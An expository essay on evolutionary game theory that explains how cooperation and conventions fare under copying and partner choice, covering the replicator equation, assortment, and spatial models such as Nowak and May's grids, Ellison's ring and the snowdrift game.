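# Which conventions survive when agents copy neighbours and rewire towards similar others: cooperation and defection on changing networks

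## Games, conventions and the well-mixed prediction

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population when the payoff from each behaviour depends on how common the others are. Biologists developed it to explain animal conflict, where a successful strategy spreads because its carriers leave more offspring. Economists, sociologists and philosophers later applied it to cases where a strategy spreads because people copy it, and most of the mathematics still applies.

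In one branch of the field, agents on a network play a simple game with their neighbours. Each agent sometimes copies a neighbour who is doing better, and sometimes replaces one of its ties with a new one, often to an agent like itself. The population may settle on cooperation, on defection, or on several groups with different habits. To tell whether the network affected the result, researchers usually compare it with what the same agents would do in a well-mixed population, where every agent is equally likely to meet every other. The behaviour of a well-mixed population is simple enough to work out by hand.

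### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma two agents each choose to cooperate or to defect. Mutual cooperation pays each of them $R$, mutual defection pays each of them $P$, and when the choices differ the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when $T > R > P > S$. Defecting then earns more whatever the partner does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. (Some authors also require $R$ to exceed the average of $T$ and $S$, so that a pair who meet repeatedly can't do better by taking turns at exploiting each other.)

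Many network models use a version of the prisoner's dilemma with only two parameters. A cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give each partner a benefit $b$, with $b > c > 0$, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing.

| Payoff to the row agent | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $R = b - c$ | $S = -c$ |
| Defect | $T = b$ | $P = 0$ |

In this version, switching from cooperation to defection raises an agent's payoff by exactly $c$, whether its partner cooperates or defects. With general payoffs, the gain can depend on the partner's strategy, and this difference matters once agents stop meeting at random.

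The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau about hunters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives a version in which a stag hunter gets 2 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, while a hare hunter always gets 1. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (2015) states the general ordering as $R > T \ge P > S$. The best reply is to hunt whatever the partner hunts. In the related snowdrift game, $T > R > S > P$, so the best reply is always the opposite of what the partner does, and cooperators and defectors can coexist even when everyone meets everyone.

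In a pure coordination game, agents gain only by matching. Driving on the same side of the road is the standard example. Suppose two agents who follow convention A get $a \geq 1$ each, two who follow convention B get 1 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing.

The stag hunt and the coordination game each have two stable conventions, which researchers compare by two standards. The payoff-dominant convention gives the highest payoff if everyone follows it. The risk-dominant convention is the safer choice for an agent who thinks a partner is equally likely to follow either. In the coordination game, convention A meets both standards when $a$ is above 1. In the stag hunt, the two standards can favour different conventions. With the payoffs above, stag and hare each give an average payoff of 1 against a partner who is equally likely to choose either, so neither is risk-dominant. If the hare payoff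 rises to 1.5, hare becomes risk-dominant, though everyone would still be better off if they all hunted stag.

### What counts as a convention

Most discussion of conventions starts from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 analysis, which has five clauses. Everyone conforms to some regularity, and everyone expects everyone else to. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Everyone prefers that all conform, provided at least all but one do. Finally, the same would have been true of some alternative regularity. This fifth clause captures the arbitrariness of conventions, since people who drive on the right could as well have driven on the left. Lewis also requires all five clauses to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

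Both A and B pass this test in the coordination game. In the stag hunt, hare hunting fails Lewis's fourth clause, because a hare hunter gets 1 whatever the partner does and so has no reason to want the partner to hunt hare too. Stag hunting therefore has no alternative convention and fails the fifth clause. Seumas Miller, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds it obvious that a group could have a convention of hunting stag and concludes that Lewis was wrong to require an alternative. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither cooperation nor defection passes, since an agent always prefers a cooperating partner, even while defecting.

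In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, the economist H. Peyton Young (2015) uses a looser definition that covers any behaviour people want to adhere to if they expect others to adhere to it. He does not separate conventions from customs or moral rules. Network models need a similar definition, in which a convention is a pattern of behaviour that most of a group follows and that a member does best to follow while the others do. Stag hunting and hare hunting both qualify, as does universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Universal cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma does not qualify, because any member gains $c$ by defecting. It is a convention only in a loose sense, and something other than the payoffs of a single encounter has to sustain it.

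### Evolutionary stability and the replicator equation

Robert Sugden proposed that a convention is a system of evolutionarily stable strategies, which adds a requirement to Young's: the convention must also survive the arrival of a few agents who do something else. The definition is the biologist John Maynard Smith's, from 1982, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets it out as follows. Write $\pi(\sigma \mid \mu)$ for the payoff to strategy $\sigma$ against strategy $\mu$. Then $\sigma$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every rival $\mu$, either

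$$\pi(\sigma \mid \sigma) > \pi(\mu \mid \sigma),$$

or the two sides are equal and $\pi(\sigma \mid \mu) > \pi(\mu \mid \mu)$.

A few newcomers in a large population almost always meet the established strategy, so whether they spread usually depends on how their payoff against it compares with its payoff against itself. If those payoffs are equal, the outcome depends on how each strategy does against the newcomers. Defection is evolutionarily stable in the prisoner's dilemma because $P > S$, and cooperation is not because $T > R$. In the coordination game and the stag hunt, both uniform states are stable.

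This test covers small disturbances only. To follow a population from any starting point one needs a rule of motion, and the standard one is the replicator equation. In words, a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to that share and to how far the strategy's payoff exceeds the population average. If a share $x$ plays A and the rest play B, with average payoffs $f_A$ and $f_B$, then

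$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(f_A - \bar f) = x(1-x)(f_A - f_B),$$

where $\bar f$ is the average over everyone. Taylor and Jonker introduced the equation in 1978 with reproduction in mind, but it also describes copying. Suppose each agent looks at a random member of the population and, if that member earned more, adopts its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule yields the replicator equation.

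Now let $x$ be the share of cooperators in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator earns $bx - c$ on average and a defector earns $bx$. The difference is $-c$ at every $x$, so

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -c\,x(1-x).$$

Cooperation declines from any mixed starting point. The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks as $e^{-ct}$, so a population with 99 cooperators for every defector reaches an even split at time $4.6/c$ and has 99 defectors for every cooperator at $9.2/c$. The average payoff, $x(b-c)$, falls along with $x$, even though each agent is trying to do better. Cooperation also declines under general payoffs, because cooperators' payoff minus defectors', $x(R-T) + (1-x)(S-P)$, is a sum of terms that are never positive. Cooperation persists only in a population with no defectors, where agents have no defection to copy.

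In the coordination game an A-follower earns $ax$ and a B-follower earns $1-x$. A spreads when $ax > 1-x$, which is to say above the threshold

$$x^* = \frac{1}{1+a}.$$

For equally good conventions the threshold is one half. For $a=2$ it is one third, and for $a=9$ one tenth. If the share following A starts above the threshold, everyone ends up following A, and if it starts below, everyone ends up following B, so the worse convention can win if it starts out common enough. A population exactly at the threshold stays there, but any small change moves it away. A well-mixed population therefore never keeps two conventions for long, so when a model produces separate groups with different conventions, some departure from random mixing must be the cause.

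### Finite populations and rare mistakes

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population. In a finite population, a single newcomer's strategy can spread to everyone by chance, and the probability that it spreads to everyone is its fixation probability. If the strategy doesn't affect payoffs, each of the $N$ agents is equally likely to be the source of the eventual population, so this probability is $1/N$. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues propose that a strategy is stable in a population of size $N$ if a single newcomer does worse than the incumbents and has a fixation probability below $1/N$.

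They derive a rule for two strategies that are each the best reply to themselves. When payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction and the population is large, selection favours a newcomer's takeover if its replicator threshold $x^*$ is below one third. In the coordination game with $a = 2$, the threshold is exactly one third. Putting the game's payoffs into their formula shows that, in any population larger than two, a single follower of A has a greater than $1/N$ chance of taking over if $a$ exceeds 2 and a smaller chance if $a$ is less than 2. For selection to favour one-shot cooperation, the same formula requires $-b > c(N-1)$, which no positive $b$ and $c$ can satisfy, so a finite population is not enough on its own to make cooperation succeed.

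Cooperation does better when players meet repeatedly. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, turns the game against permanent defectors into a stag hunt if encounters last long enough. With $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, Nowak and colleagues find that selection favours a lone tit-for-tat player when encounters average more than 10.5 rounds in a population of three, 6.75 in a population of four, and 3 in a large one.

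*On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models* shows that even a large finite population can behave differently from an infinite one. At any finite size, there are plausible situations in which selection opposes a mutant's initial spread but favours its takeover of the population.

Another way to test a convention is to let agents keep making mistakes. In one model that Young describes, an agent picks the best reply to its neighbours' current behaviour with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random action with probability $\varepsilon$. The population never settles permanently, but over a long run it spends a definite fraction of its time in each state. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) describes a state as stochastically stable if it "retains positive stationary probability when mistakes become arbitrarily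 rare". In two-strategy coordination games of the kind described here, the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable, though it may not have the highest payoff. With the hare payoff at 1.5, a population that rarely makes mistakes spends nearly all its time hunting hare.

Szabó and Fáth (2007) caution in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that when mistakes are rare or the population is large, leaving a convention that is not stochastically stable can take an extremely long time, so the population may never reach a stochastically stable one in practice.

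The tests can give different results for the same game. When $a = 1.5$, both conventions are evolutionarily stable. Neither is expected to replace the other from a single follower, which *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* labels bi-stability. Yet only A is stochastically stable. Most simulations have a finite population, a finite running time and perhaps a little mutation, so "stable" in a simulation paper can refer to any of these tests.

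### Networks and update rules

A network consists of agents and the ties between them. An agent's degree is its number of neighbours, and a hub is an agent with far more neighbours than most. Clustering is the chance that two neighbours of the same agent are also neighbours of each other. A well-mixed population is the special case where every agent has a tie to every other. Models differ in whether an agent's payoff is the total over its neighbours or the average. This choice matters because, with totals, a cooperating hub among cooperators can get a higher payoff than any of its neighbours.

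An update rule says how an agent changes strategy. The simplest has each agent copy whichever neighbour earned most, if that neighbour earned more than the agent itself. Another common choice is the Fermi rule. Agent $i$ picks a random neighbour $j$ and copies it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[(P_i - P_j)/K]},$$

where $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the two agents' payoffs and $K$ sets the amount of noise. At $K = 0.1$, which *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) calls a typical choice, an agent copies an equally successful neighbour half the time, a neighbour who is 0.1 ahead 73% of the time, and a neighbour who is 0.1 behind 27% of the time.

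In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak compare three biologically inspired update rules. Under death-birth updating, a random agent gives up its strategy and its neighbours compete to replace it, with higher payoffs making a neighbour more likely to win. Imitation updating is similar, except that the agent's own strategy also competes. Under birth-death updating, the whole population competes to reproduce, and the winner's strategy replaces that of a random neighbour. The differences between update rules matter for cooperation. *When groups attract* (2026) reports that on many networks cooperation does better under death-birth updating than when agents compare themselves with one random neighbour, as under the Fermi rule.

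Young's agents choose the best reply to what their neighbours are doing instead of copying them. In a coordination game, this often produces much the same outcome as copying. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma on a fixed network, it leads straight to defection, because defection is the best reply to every possible neighbourhood. Cooperation in such models therefore depends on agents who consider what others earned rather than what they themselves would earn by switching.

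### Three kinds of partner choice

When ties can change, a model also needs a rewiring speed (how often ties change relative to strategies) and a rule for which ties agents replace. Papers often use "homophily", a tendency to form or keep ties with similar agents, for several quite different rules of this kind.

Under defector-avoiding rewiring, both cooperators and defectors replace their ties to defectors, so defectors lose partners of both kinds. Under homophilic rewiring by strategy, agents replace ties to those who play differently. Cooperators still drop defectors, but two defectors keep their tie, so groups of defectors build up alongside groups of cooperators. If this goes far enough, the network may split into parts with no ties between them. Both rules keep ties between cooperators and remove ties between cooperators and defectors, so readers cannot distinguish the rules from a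 study that reports only what cooperators do.

Agents may also prefer partners who share a visible trait, such as a colour, an accent or a group label. This preference sorts agents by strategy only if the trait is correlated with strategy. In a coordination game there is no defector to avoid, so the only reasons to rewire are to find partners with the same convention or the same trait.

### The assortment rule

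What partner choice can change is who meets whom, and one number, assortment, summarises the simplest case. Suppose, following a scheme of Alan Grafen's that *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) uses, that with probability $r$ an agent meets someone with its own strategy and with probability $1-r$ it meets a random member of the population. If a share $x$ cooperates, a cooperator meets a cooperator with probability $r + (1-r)x$, and a defector meets one with probability $(1-r)x$. Their average payoffs are

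$$f_C = b[r + (1-r)x] - c, \qquad f_D = b(1-r)x,$$

and the difference is $rb - c$. Cooperation spreads if

$$rb > c.$$

The condition does not depend on the share $x$, so it is the same for rare cooperators to spread as for common ones to resist defectors. If the benefit is three times the cost, $r$ must exceed one third.

This has the form of Hamilton's rule from evolutionary biology, in which $r$ measures genetic relatedness, but the derivation doesn't assume kinship. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* defines $r$ more generally as a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one, which can be measured in a population. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* measured $r$ in simulations of moving agents that form groups, and found that cooperators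 increased when $rb > c$, as predicted.

The agreement supports the algebra, but the condition is close to an accounting identity and leaves open the hard question of where $r$ comes from and whether it lasts. If members of two equally large trait groups meet only their own kind, and one group has 80% cooperators and the other 20%, a cooperator meets cooperators 68% of the time and a defector meets them 32% of the time. This gives $r = 0.36$, enough for cooperators to earn more than defectors on average at $b = 3c$. If both groups had 50% cooperators, the same segregation would give $r = 0$. Inside each group a defector still earns $c$ more than a cooperator, so copying between group members erodes cooperators' overall advantage unless something renews the difference between the groups.

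The simple condition also depends on the $b, c$ payoffs. With $T=5$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, rare cooperators spread when $r$ exceeds 1/3 but take over completely only when it exceeds 1/2. Between these values, the two strategies coexist. If $T$ is lowered to 3.5, common cooperators resist invasion by defectors when $r$ exceeds 0.2, while rare cooperators still need $r$ above 1/3 to spread. Between 0.2 and 1/3, the outcome depends on the initial share of cooperators. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* also describes a range where full cooperation and full defection are both stable.

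The same calculation works for two conventions. With $x$ now the share following A, an A-follower earns $a[r + (1-r)x]$ and a B-follower earns $1 - (1-r)x$. A does better above

$$x^* = \frac{1 - ar}{(1-r)(1+a)}.$$

For $a = 2$, the threshold is 1/3 without assortment, 2/9 at $r = 0.25$ and 1/9 at $r = 0.4$. It reaches zero at $r = 0.5$, and from that point A can spread from even a handful of followers. Early followers of a better convention lose mainly through mismatches with the majority, and assortment reduces these mismatches. For equally good conventions ($a = 1$), the threshold stays at one half for every $r$ below 1. Assortment then favours neither convention, but it still makes mismatches rarer and so weakens the pressure to conform.

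### Whom one plays and whom one copies

All of these thresholds assume that assortment governs play alone. Agents meet their own type more often in the game, but when they look for someone to copy they still sample the entire population. Assortment can just as well govern copying. Suppose an agent looking for a model finds one of its own type with probability $s$ and a random member of the population otherwise. Looking at one's own type changes nothing, so only the remaining fraction of comparisons can move the population, and the replicator equation for cooperation becomes

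$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1-s)\,x(1-x)(rb - c).$$

In this idealised setting, assortment in play determines the direction of change, and assortment in copying determines its speed. If play is random ($r = 0$), selective copying can slow the decline of cooperators but not reverse it. If copying is completely selective ($s = 1$), nothing changes, and a group can keep the worse of two conventions indefinitely because its members never look at anyone who follows the better one.

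In real networks, the neighbours an agent can copy are not typical of their type. A cooperator next to a defector has at least one partner who gives it nothing, so the cooperators that defectors see tend to have lower payoffs than other cooperators. Some models therefore use two networks. In *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* (2026), a fixed interaction network determines who plays whom, while a learning network that changes over time determines who can observe and imitate whom. Earlier theory predicted that cooperation is always harder when the two networks differ. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* reports simulations that mostly support this, with exceptions. In a group version of the dilemma where agents played only with immediate neighbours, cooperation fell as the range of copying widened, then recovered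 or at least stopped falling as it widened further.

When agents play the game and copy strategies on the same network, changing partners affects both payoffs and copying. If a cooperator drops a defector, it stops providing a benefit to that defector, and the defector can no longer copy it.

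## Clusters on fixed grids and rings, from 1992

When everyone meets everyone, cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma earn less than defectors, and copying eliminates them. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May tried the same two strategies on a square grid, in *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*, and cooperation survived. Each cell holds one agent, which always cooperates or always defects. In each round an agent plays its neighbours in the surrounding cells and adds up its payoffs. Then all the agents update at once, each copying the strategy of the highest earner among itself and its neighbours. The ties never change, and only the starting arrangement can be random.

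Over a wide range of payoffs, cooperators and defectors persisted together indefinitely. This surprised people because nearly all earlier work on the problem had relied on repeated play between agents with memories, as in tit-for-tat, while Nowak and May's agents remember nothing and treat all their neighbours alike. Robert Axelrod had already pointed to a possible role for spatial structure in 1984, but *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) traces the large literature on games on grids to the 1992 paper. In a follow-up, Nowak and May described some patterns that settle down and others that keep changing chaotically. Symmetrical starting arrangements can unfold into what they called "evolutionary kaleidoscopes".

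### A block of nine cooperators

The mechanism is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose each agent has eight neighbours (the cells a chess king could reach), with $R=1$, $S=P=0$ and $T>1$, so that an agent's payoff is its number of cooperating neighbours, multiplied by $T$ if the agent defects. The starting arrangement is a 3 by 3 block of cooperators on a grid otherwise filled with defectors.

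| Agent | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator in the centre | 8 | $8$ |
| Cooperator in the middle of a side | 5 | $5$ |
| Cooperator at a corner | 3 | $3$ |
| Defector facing the middle of a side | 3 | $3T$ |
| Defector facing the end of a side | 2 | $2T$ |
| Defector diagonally off a corner | 1 | $T$ |

All eight outer cooperators touch the centre, which earns 8, so they defect only if they also touch a defector that earns more than 8. This requires $3T > 8$. The surrounding defectors don't touch the centre. The highest-earning cooperator that any of them touches is in the middle of a side and earns 5, so the defectors along the sides start cooperating only if $5 > 3T$.

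The block therefore grows when $T$ is below $5/3$, though the four defectors diagonally adjacent to its corners start cooperating in the same round only if $T$ is below 1.5. Between $5/3$ and $8/3$ the block stays the same size. Above $8/3$ the eight outer cooperators all defect in the first round, and the one in the centre defects in the next.

A single cooperator earns nothing and disappears immediately. In a 2 by 2 block, each cooperator earns 3 and the best-placed defectors earn $2T$, so the block vanishes once $T$ exceeds 1.5. A 3 by 3 block is the smallest square containing a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate, and that cooperator's payoff keeps the others cooperating.

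### Which shapes carry the cooperation

This arithmetic shows what happens to an isolated block, but not how often such blocks form from a random start or how much of the cooperation they account for. Segovia-Martin (2026) measured both in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*. He used 10,000 agents on a 100 by 100 grid whose opposite edges join, with the payoffs and update rule above. He compared this grid with a random network of the same size, in which every agent also has exactly eight neighbours but those neighbours are rarely linked to each other. On average, half the agents cooperated at the start. He ran each setting 1,000 times for 100 rounds, and a program classified the clusters of cooperators by shape. The final shares of cooperators were as follows.

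| $T$ | Grid | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 94.5% | 91.4% |
| 1.20 | 89.7% | 49.9% |
| 1.40 | 82.4% | 21.1% |
| 1.55 | 88.3% | 0.3% |
| 1.60 | 43.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.65 | 20.9% | 0.3% |
| 1.70 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 2.00 | 0.0008% | 0.03% |

Even at $T=1$ the grid doesn't reach full cooperation, because thin lines of defectors survive between the cooperating regions. A defector in a straight line has six cooperating neighbours and earns $6T$, while the cooperators it touches earn only 5. Those cooperators also touch other cooperators who earn 8, so the line doesn't widen until $T$ passes $4/3$. Segovia-Martin sees thicker lines at $T=1.4$.

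The collapse starts slightly before $5/3$. A 3 by 3 block can still grow at $T=1.6$, but he finds that the other shapes, which had supplied most of the growth at lower $T$, have stopped expanding or become unstable. A likely reason is that at $T=1.6$ a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 8, as much as any cooperator can. At 1.60 and 1.65, the average run still contained more than 60 changing clusters when it stopped, so the figures for these values describe populations that had not settled.

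Above $T=5/3$, every surviving cluster on the grid was a filled rectangle at least three cells wide. At $T=1.7$, 77% of them were 3 by 3 blocks and 19% were 3 by 4. There was about one cluster for every four runs, so at least three quarters of the runs ended with no cooperators. Segovia-Martin concludes that cooperation falls mainly because durable blocks rarely form. A stray cooperator near a partly formed block raises the payoffs of the defectors around it. At $T=1.7$, a defector that touches three members of a block and two strays earns 8.5, more than even the cooperator at the block's centre.

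Cooperators can't form blocks on the random network, and the clusters that survive at high $T$ are mostly stars. In a star, one cooperator, the hub, has eight cooperating neighbours, the leaves, which have no other cooperating neighbours. A leaf earns only 1, less than the defectors next to it, but it keeps cooperating because it is also next to the hub, which earns 8. The only cooperators next to the outside defectors are leaves, so those defectors have no reason to switch. A complete star could therefore last, without growing, at any $T$ below 8. Between $T=1.65$ and $1.95$, simple stars and a twin version with two hubs and fourteen leaves made up 80 to 90% of the stable clusters.

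The random network thus supports much less cooperation than the grid at moderate $T$ and slightly more at high $T$, though every agent has eight neighbours in both. The comparison also depends on the update rule. Doebeli and Hauert report that when simulated agents copied probabilistically, cooperators survived over a wider range of payoffs on random networks of equal degree than on grids.

All of these results use a mild version of the dilemma, because with $S=P=0$ a cooperator facing a defector earns the same as a defector would. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, note that these payoffs mark the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. They simulated the version in which cooperators bear a cost $c$ for each partner, with eight neighbours and probabilistic copying. A small block of cooperators could spread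 only if $c$ was below about 15% of $b$, meaning $b/c$ had to exceed about 6.7 (a later rule compares this ratio with the number of neighbours). At 14%, a cluster needed about 60 members to survive.

The range is so narrow partly because clustering also works against cooperators. A cooperator in a cluster earns a high payoff, but the neighbours who could copy it mostly cooperate already. In biological terms, cooperators compete with each other for sites. Doebeli and Hauert cite two models from 1992 in which this competition entirely cancels the benefit of clustering. They consider those models too pessimistic, since cooperation does survive on grids, but agree that the competition limits how far cooperation can spread.

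### Conventions on a ring

Economists were meanwhile studying local interaction in coordination games. In a large well-mixed population, best-replying agents may take an extremely long time to reach the risk-dominant convention. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) showed that agents can reach it far sooner when they play only with a few neighbours.

Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each plays a stag hunt with the neighbour on each side. Two stag hunters get 2 each, a stag hunter paired with a hare hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 1.5. Everyone hunts stag until two adjacent agents switch to hare by mistake. Hare hunting then spreads as follows.

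1. Each of the two has one neighbour who hunts hare and one who hunts stag. Against that mixture stag pays 1 on average and hare pays 1.5, so both keep hunting hare.
2. The stag hunters on either side of the pair now face the same mixture. Hare is the best reply for them too, and they switch.
3. The group has grown to four, and the next two stag hunters are in the position their neighbours were in a moment ago. This continues until the whole ring hunts hare.

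Even one mistake can be enough to spread hare hunting through a ring of stag hunters, if a neighbour revises its choice before the agent that made the mistake goes back to stag. But a group of stag hunters in a ring of hare hunters shrinks, because the agents at its two ends each face one stag hunter and one hare hunter and so return to hare.

The argument works because a risk-dominant choice is the best reply whenever half of an agent's neighbours make it. Weidenholzer (2010) explains in the survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* that if each agent plays with $k$ neighbours on each side, $k$ adjacent adopters can start the spread and $k+1$ are certain to. Leaving the risk-dominant convention takes at least one mistake for every $k+1$ agents around the ring, and in a large population that many well-placed mistakes almost never happen at once.

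In a well-mixed population the first adopters have no such local majority. With the payoffs above, hunting hare becomes the best reply only when at least a quarter of the others already do it, so about $(N-1)/4$ agents must switch to hare by mistake at roughly the same time. If each mistake has a small probability $\varepsilon$, the expected wait is of order $\varepsilon^{-(N-1)/4}$ in the mixed population and $\varepsilon^{-k}$ on the ring. For 101 agents, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $k=1$, that is roughly $10^{50}$ rounds in the mixed population and $10^{2}$ on the ring. With 1,001 agents the mixed-population estimate rises to $10^{500}$ and the ring estimate doesn't change. These estimates leave out the time the convention needs to travel around the ring, which grows only in proportion to the ring's length. Ellison therefore concludes that history largely decides the outcome in large mixed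 populations, while evolutionary forces may decide it when agents have few neighbours.

The ring also makes the prediction less sensitive to assumptions about mistakes. Weidenholzer gives the example of a mixed population of 101 that needs 40 mistakes to reach the risk-dominant convention and 60 to leave it. If each mistake by followers of the other convention is as improbable as two ordinary ones, reaching the risk-dominant convention counts as 80 mistakes against 60 to leave it, and the prediction reverses. On a large ring, that change would at most double the small number of mistakes needed to start the convention's spread, while the number needed to undo it would still grow with the population.

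The hunters in the example end up worse off, with 1.5 each instead of 2, and they get there sooner because they have few neighbours. Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998), in *Coordination and local interaction*, found something similar in a laboratory experiment where people repeatedly played a three-player coordination game. Those in fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant convention, while those who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. In further experiments, *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* found that the size of the neighbourhood around the circle made no difference in the long run. This is consistent with Ellison's account, in which neighbourhood size affects how quickly players reach the final state but not which state they reach.

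A convention spreads unusually easily on a ring, because an agent at the edge of a group always has half its neighbours inside it. In a network with tightly knit communities, two conventions can last side by side. With the same stag hunt payoffs, a community of stag hunters can resist a population of hare hunters if every member has more than three quarters of its ties inside the community, because hunting stag then gives each of them an average payoff above 1.5. Tomassini and Pestelacci (2018), in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, cite a general theorem that only uniform conventions can be equilibria if everyone has a tie to everyone else, but that mixed ones may also exist if some ties are missing. In their simulations of about 1,000 agents, clustering and community structure helped populations reach the more efficient convention.

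Missing ties can also leave a population poorly coordinated, to nobody's benefit. Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, studied random networks where agents needed different amounts of support from neighbours before adopting a convention. Full coordination was stochastically stable well beyond the conditions under which a small disturbance sets off a cascade. Yet agents who chose the best reply to their neighbours could get stuck in inefficient equilibria, and the number of these equilibria grows exponentially with the population. Rapid spread on a ring is therefore weak evidence that a convention will spread quickly on an arbitrary network.

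### Altruists who copy their neighbours

Ellison's best-replying agents would never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked (1998), in *Altruists, Egoists, and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model*, kept his ring, with one neighbour on each side, but made the agents imitate. Altruists are cooperators and egoists are defectors. An altruist adds 1 to each neighbour's payoff and subtracts a total of $C$ from its own, while an egoist gives nothing. Each agent compares the average payoffs of the altruists and egoists among itself and its two neighbours, and adopts the type that did better.

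If an egoist has two altruists on its left and two egoists on its right, the altruist next to it has one altruist neighbour and earns $1-C$. The egoist itself earns 1, and the egoist on its right earns 0 because both its neighbours are egoists, so the two egoists average $1/2$. The first egoist becomes an altruist if $1-C > 1/2$, or $C < 1/2$. Since an altruist spreads its cost over two partners, this means $b > 4c$ in the usual notation.

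When $C$ is below one half, a long row of egoists always shrinks from its ends because the egoists in its interior earn nothing. Egoists can survive among altruists only in pairs, or in a row whose length alternates between one and three. Altruists survive in rows of three or more. So if any altruists remain, they make up at least three fifths of the population. With random initial types, the chance that a ring contains a row of altruists long enough to survive approaches 1 as the ring gets larger.

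Eshel and colleagues found, "somewhat to our surprise", that rare mutations help the altruists, even though a single egoist among altruists does very well. A mutant egoist's row can't grow beyond three, and when further mutations join two such rows, the combined row shrinks again. But three adjacent mutant altruists among egoists can keep spreading. To eliminate altruism, mutations would have to break up every row of altruists at about the same time, and the number of mutations needed grows in proportion to the population. In the long run, a large population spends nearly all its time in states where at least 60% are altruists. The argument resembles Ellison's, with altruism in place of the risk-dominant convention.

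The result fails if $C$ exceeds one half, because egoists then never become altruists by imitation, and mutations leave a population of egoists.

Copying also changes the outcome of coordination games on the ring. If agents copy their best-paid neighbour, three adjacent stag hunters and the hare hunters around them all keep their conventions under the payoffs used earlier. The middle stag hunter earns 2 per partner, so the two at the ends, who average only 1, keep hunting stag. The hare hunters next to them earn 1.5, more than the 1 earned by the neighbouring stag hunter, so they don't switch either. Best-replying agents in the same arrangement would all end up hunting hare. Weidenholzer's survey covers several models in which such imitation leads locally interacting agents to the efficient convention.

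### The snowdrift game

By the early 2000s, many researchers believed that spatial structure generally favours cooperation. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli challenged this in 2004 with the snowdrift game, in which cooperation is easier to sustain even without spatial structure. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, explain the game with two drivers caught in a snowdrift. Getting home is worth $b$ to each driver, and shovelling costs $c$ in total. If both shovel, they split the cost and get $b - c/2$ each. If only one does, that driver gets $b-c$ and the other gets $b$. If neither shovels, both get nothing. As long as $b > c$, a driver does better by shovelling alone than by staying stuck, but does best when only the other driver shovels.

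In a well-mixed population, each strategy earns more than the other when it is rare enough, so the share of cooperators settles at $1 - c/(2b-c)$. If the cost of shovelling, $c$, is 80% of the benefit, $b$, a third of the population cooperates. Hauert and Doebeli found that the share is often lower on a grid, and that cooperators disappear when the cost is high.

The explanation is the shape of the clusters, which can be worked out from the payoffs used by Fu and colleagues. The table below assumes eight neighbours and a cost of 10% of the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma and about 82% in the snowdrift game. Both games are scaled so that mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1.

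| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator at the tip of a thin finger (1 cooperating neighbour) | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Defector touching only that tip | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Cooperator on a straight edge (5 cooperating neighbours) | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Defector on a straight edge (3 cooperating neighbours) | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| Defector in a gap (5 cooperating neighbours) | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| Cooperator surrounded by cooperators | 8.0 | 8.0 |

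In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator at the tip of a finger earns less than the defectors around it, so the finger retracts. Straight edges do much better, so clusters become compact. In the snowdrift game, the tip earns more than a defector that touches only the tip, so the finger gets longer. But a defector in a gap between fingers earns more than any cooperator can, so the gap stays open. The cluster therefore branches outwards, which exposes most of its members to defectors. Branching happens because the best reply in this game is to do the opposite of one's partner, which also protects rare cooperators in a mixed population.

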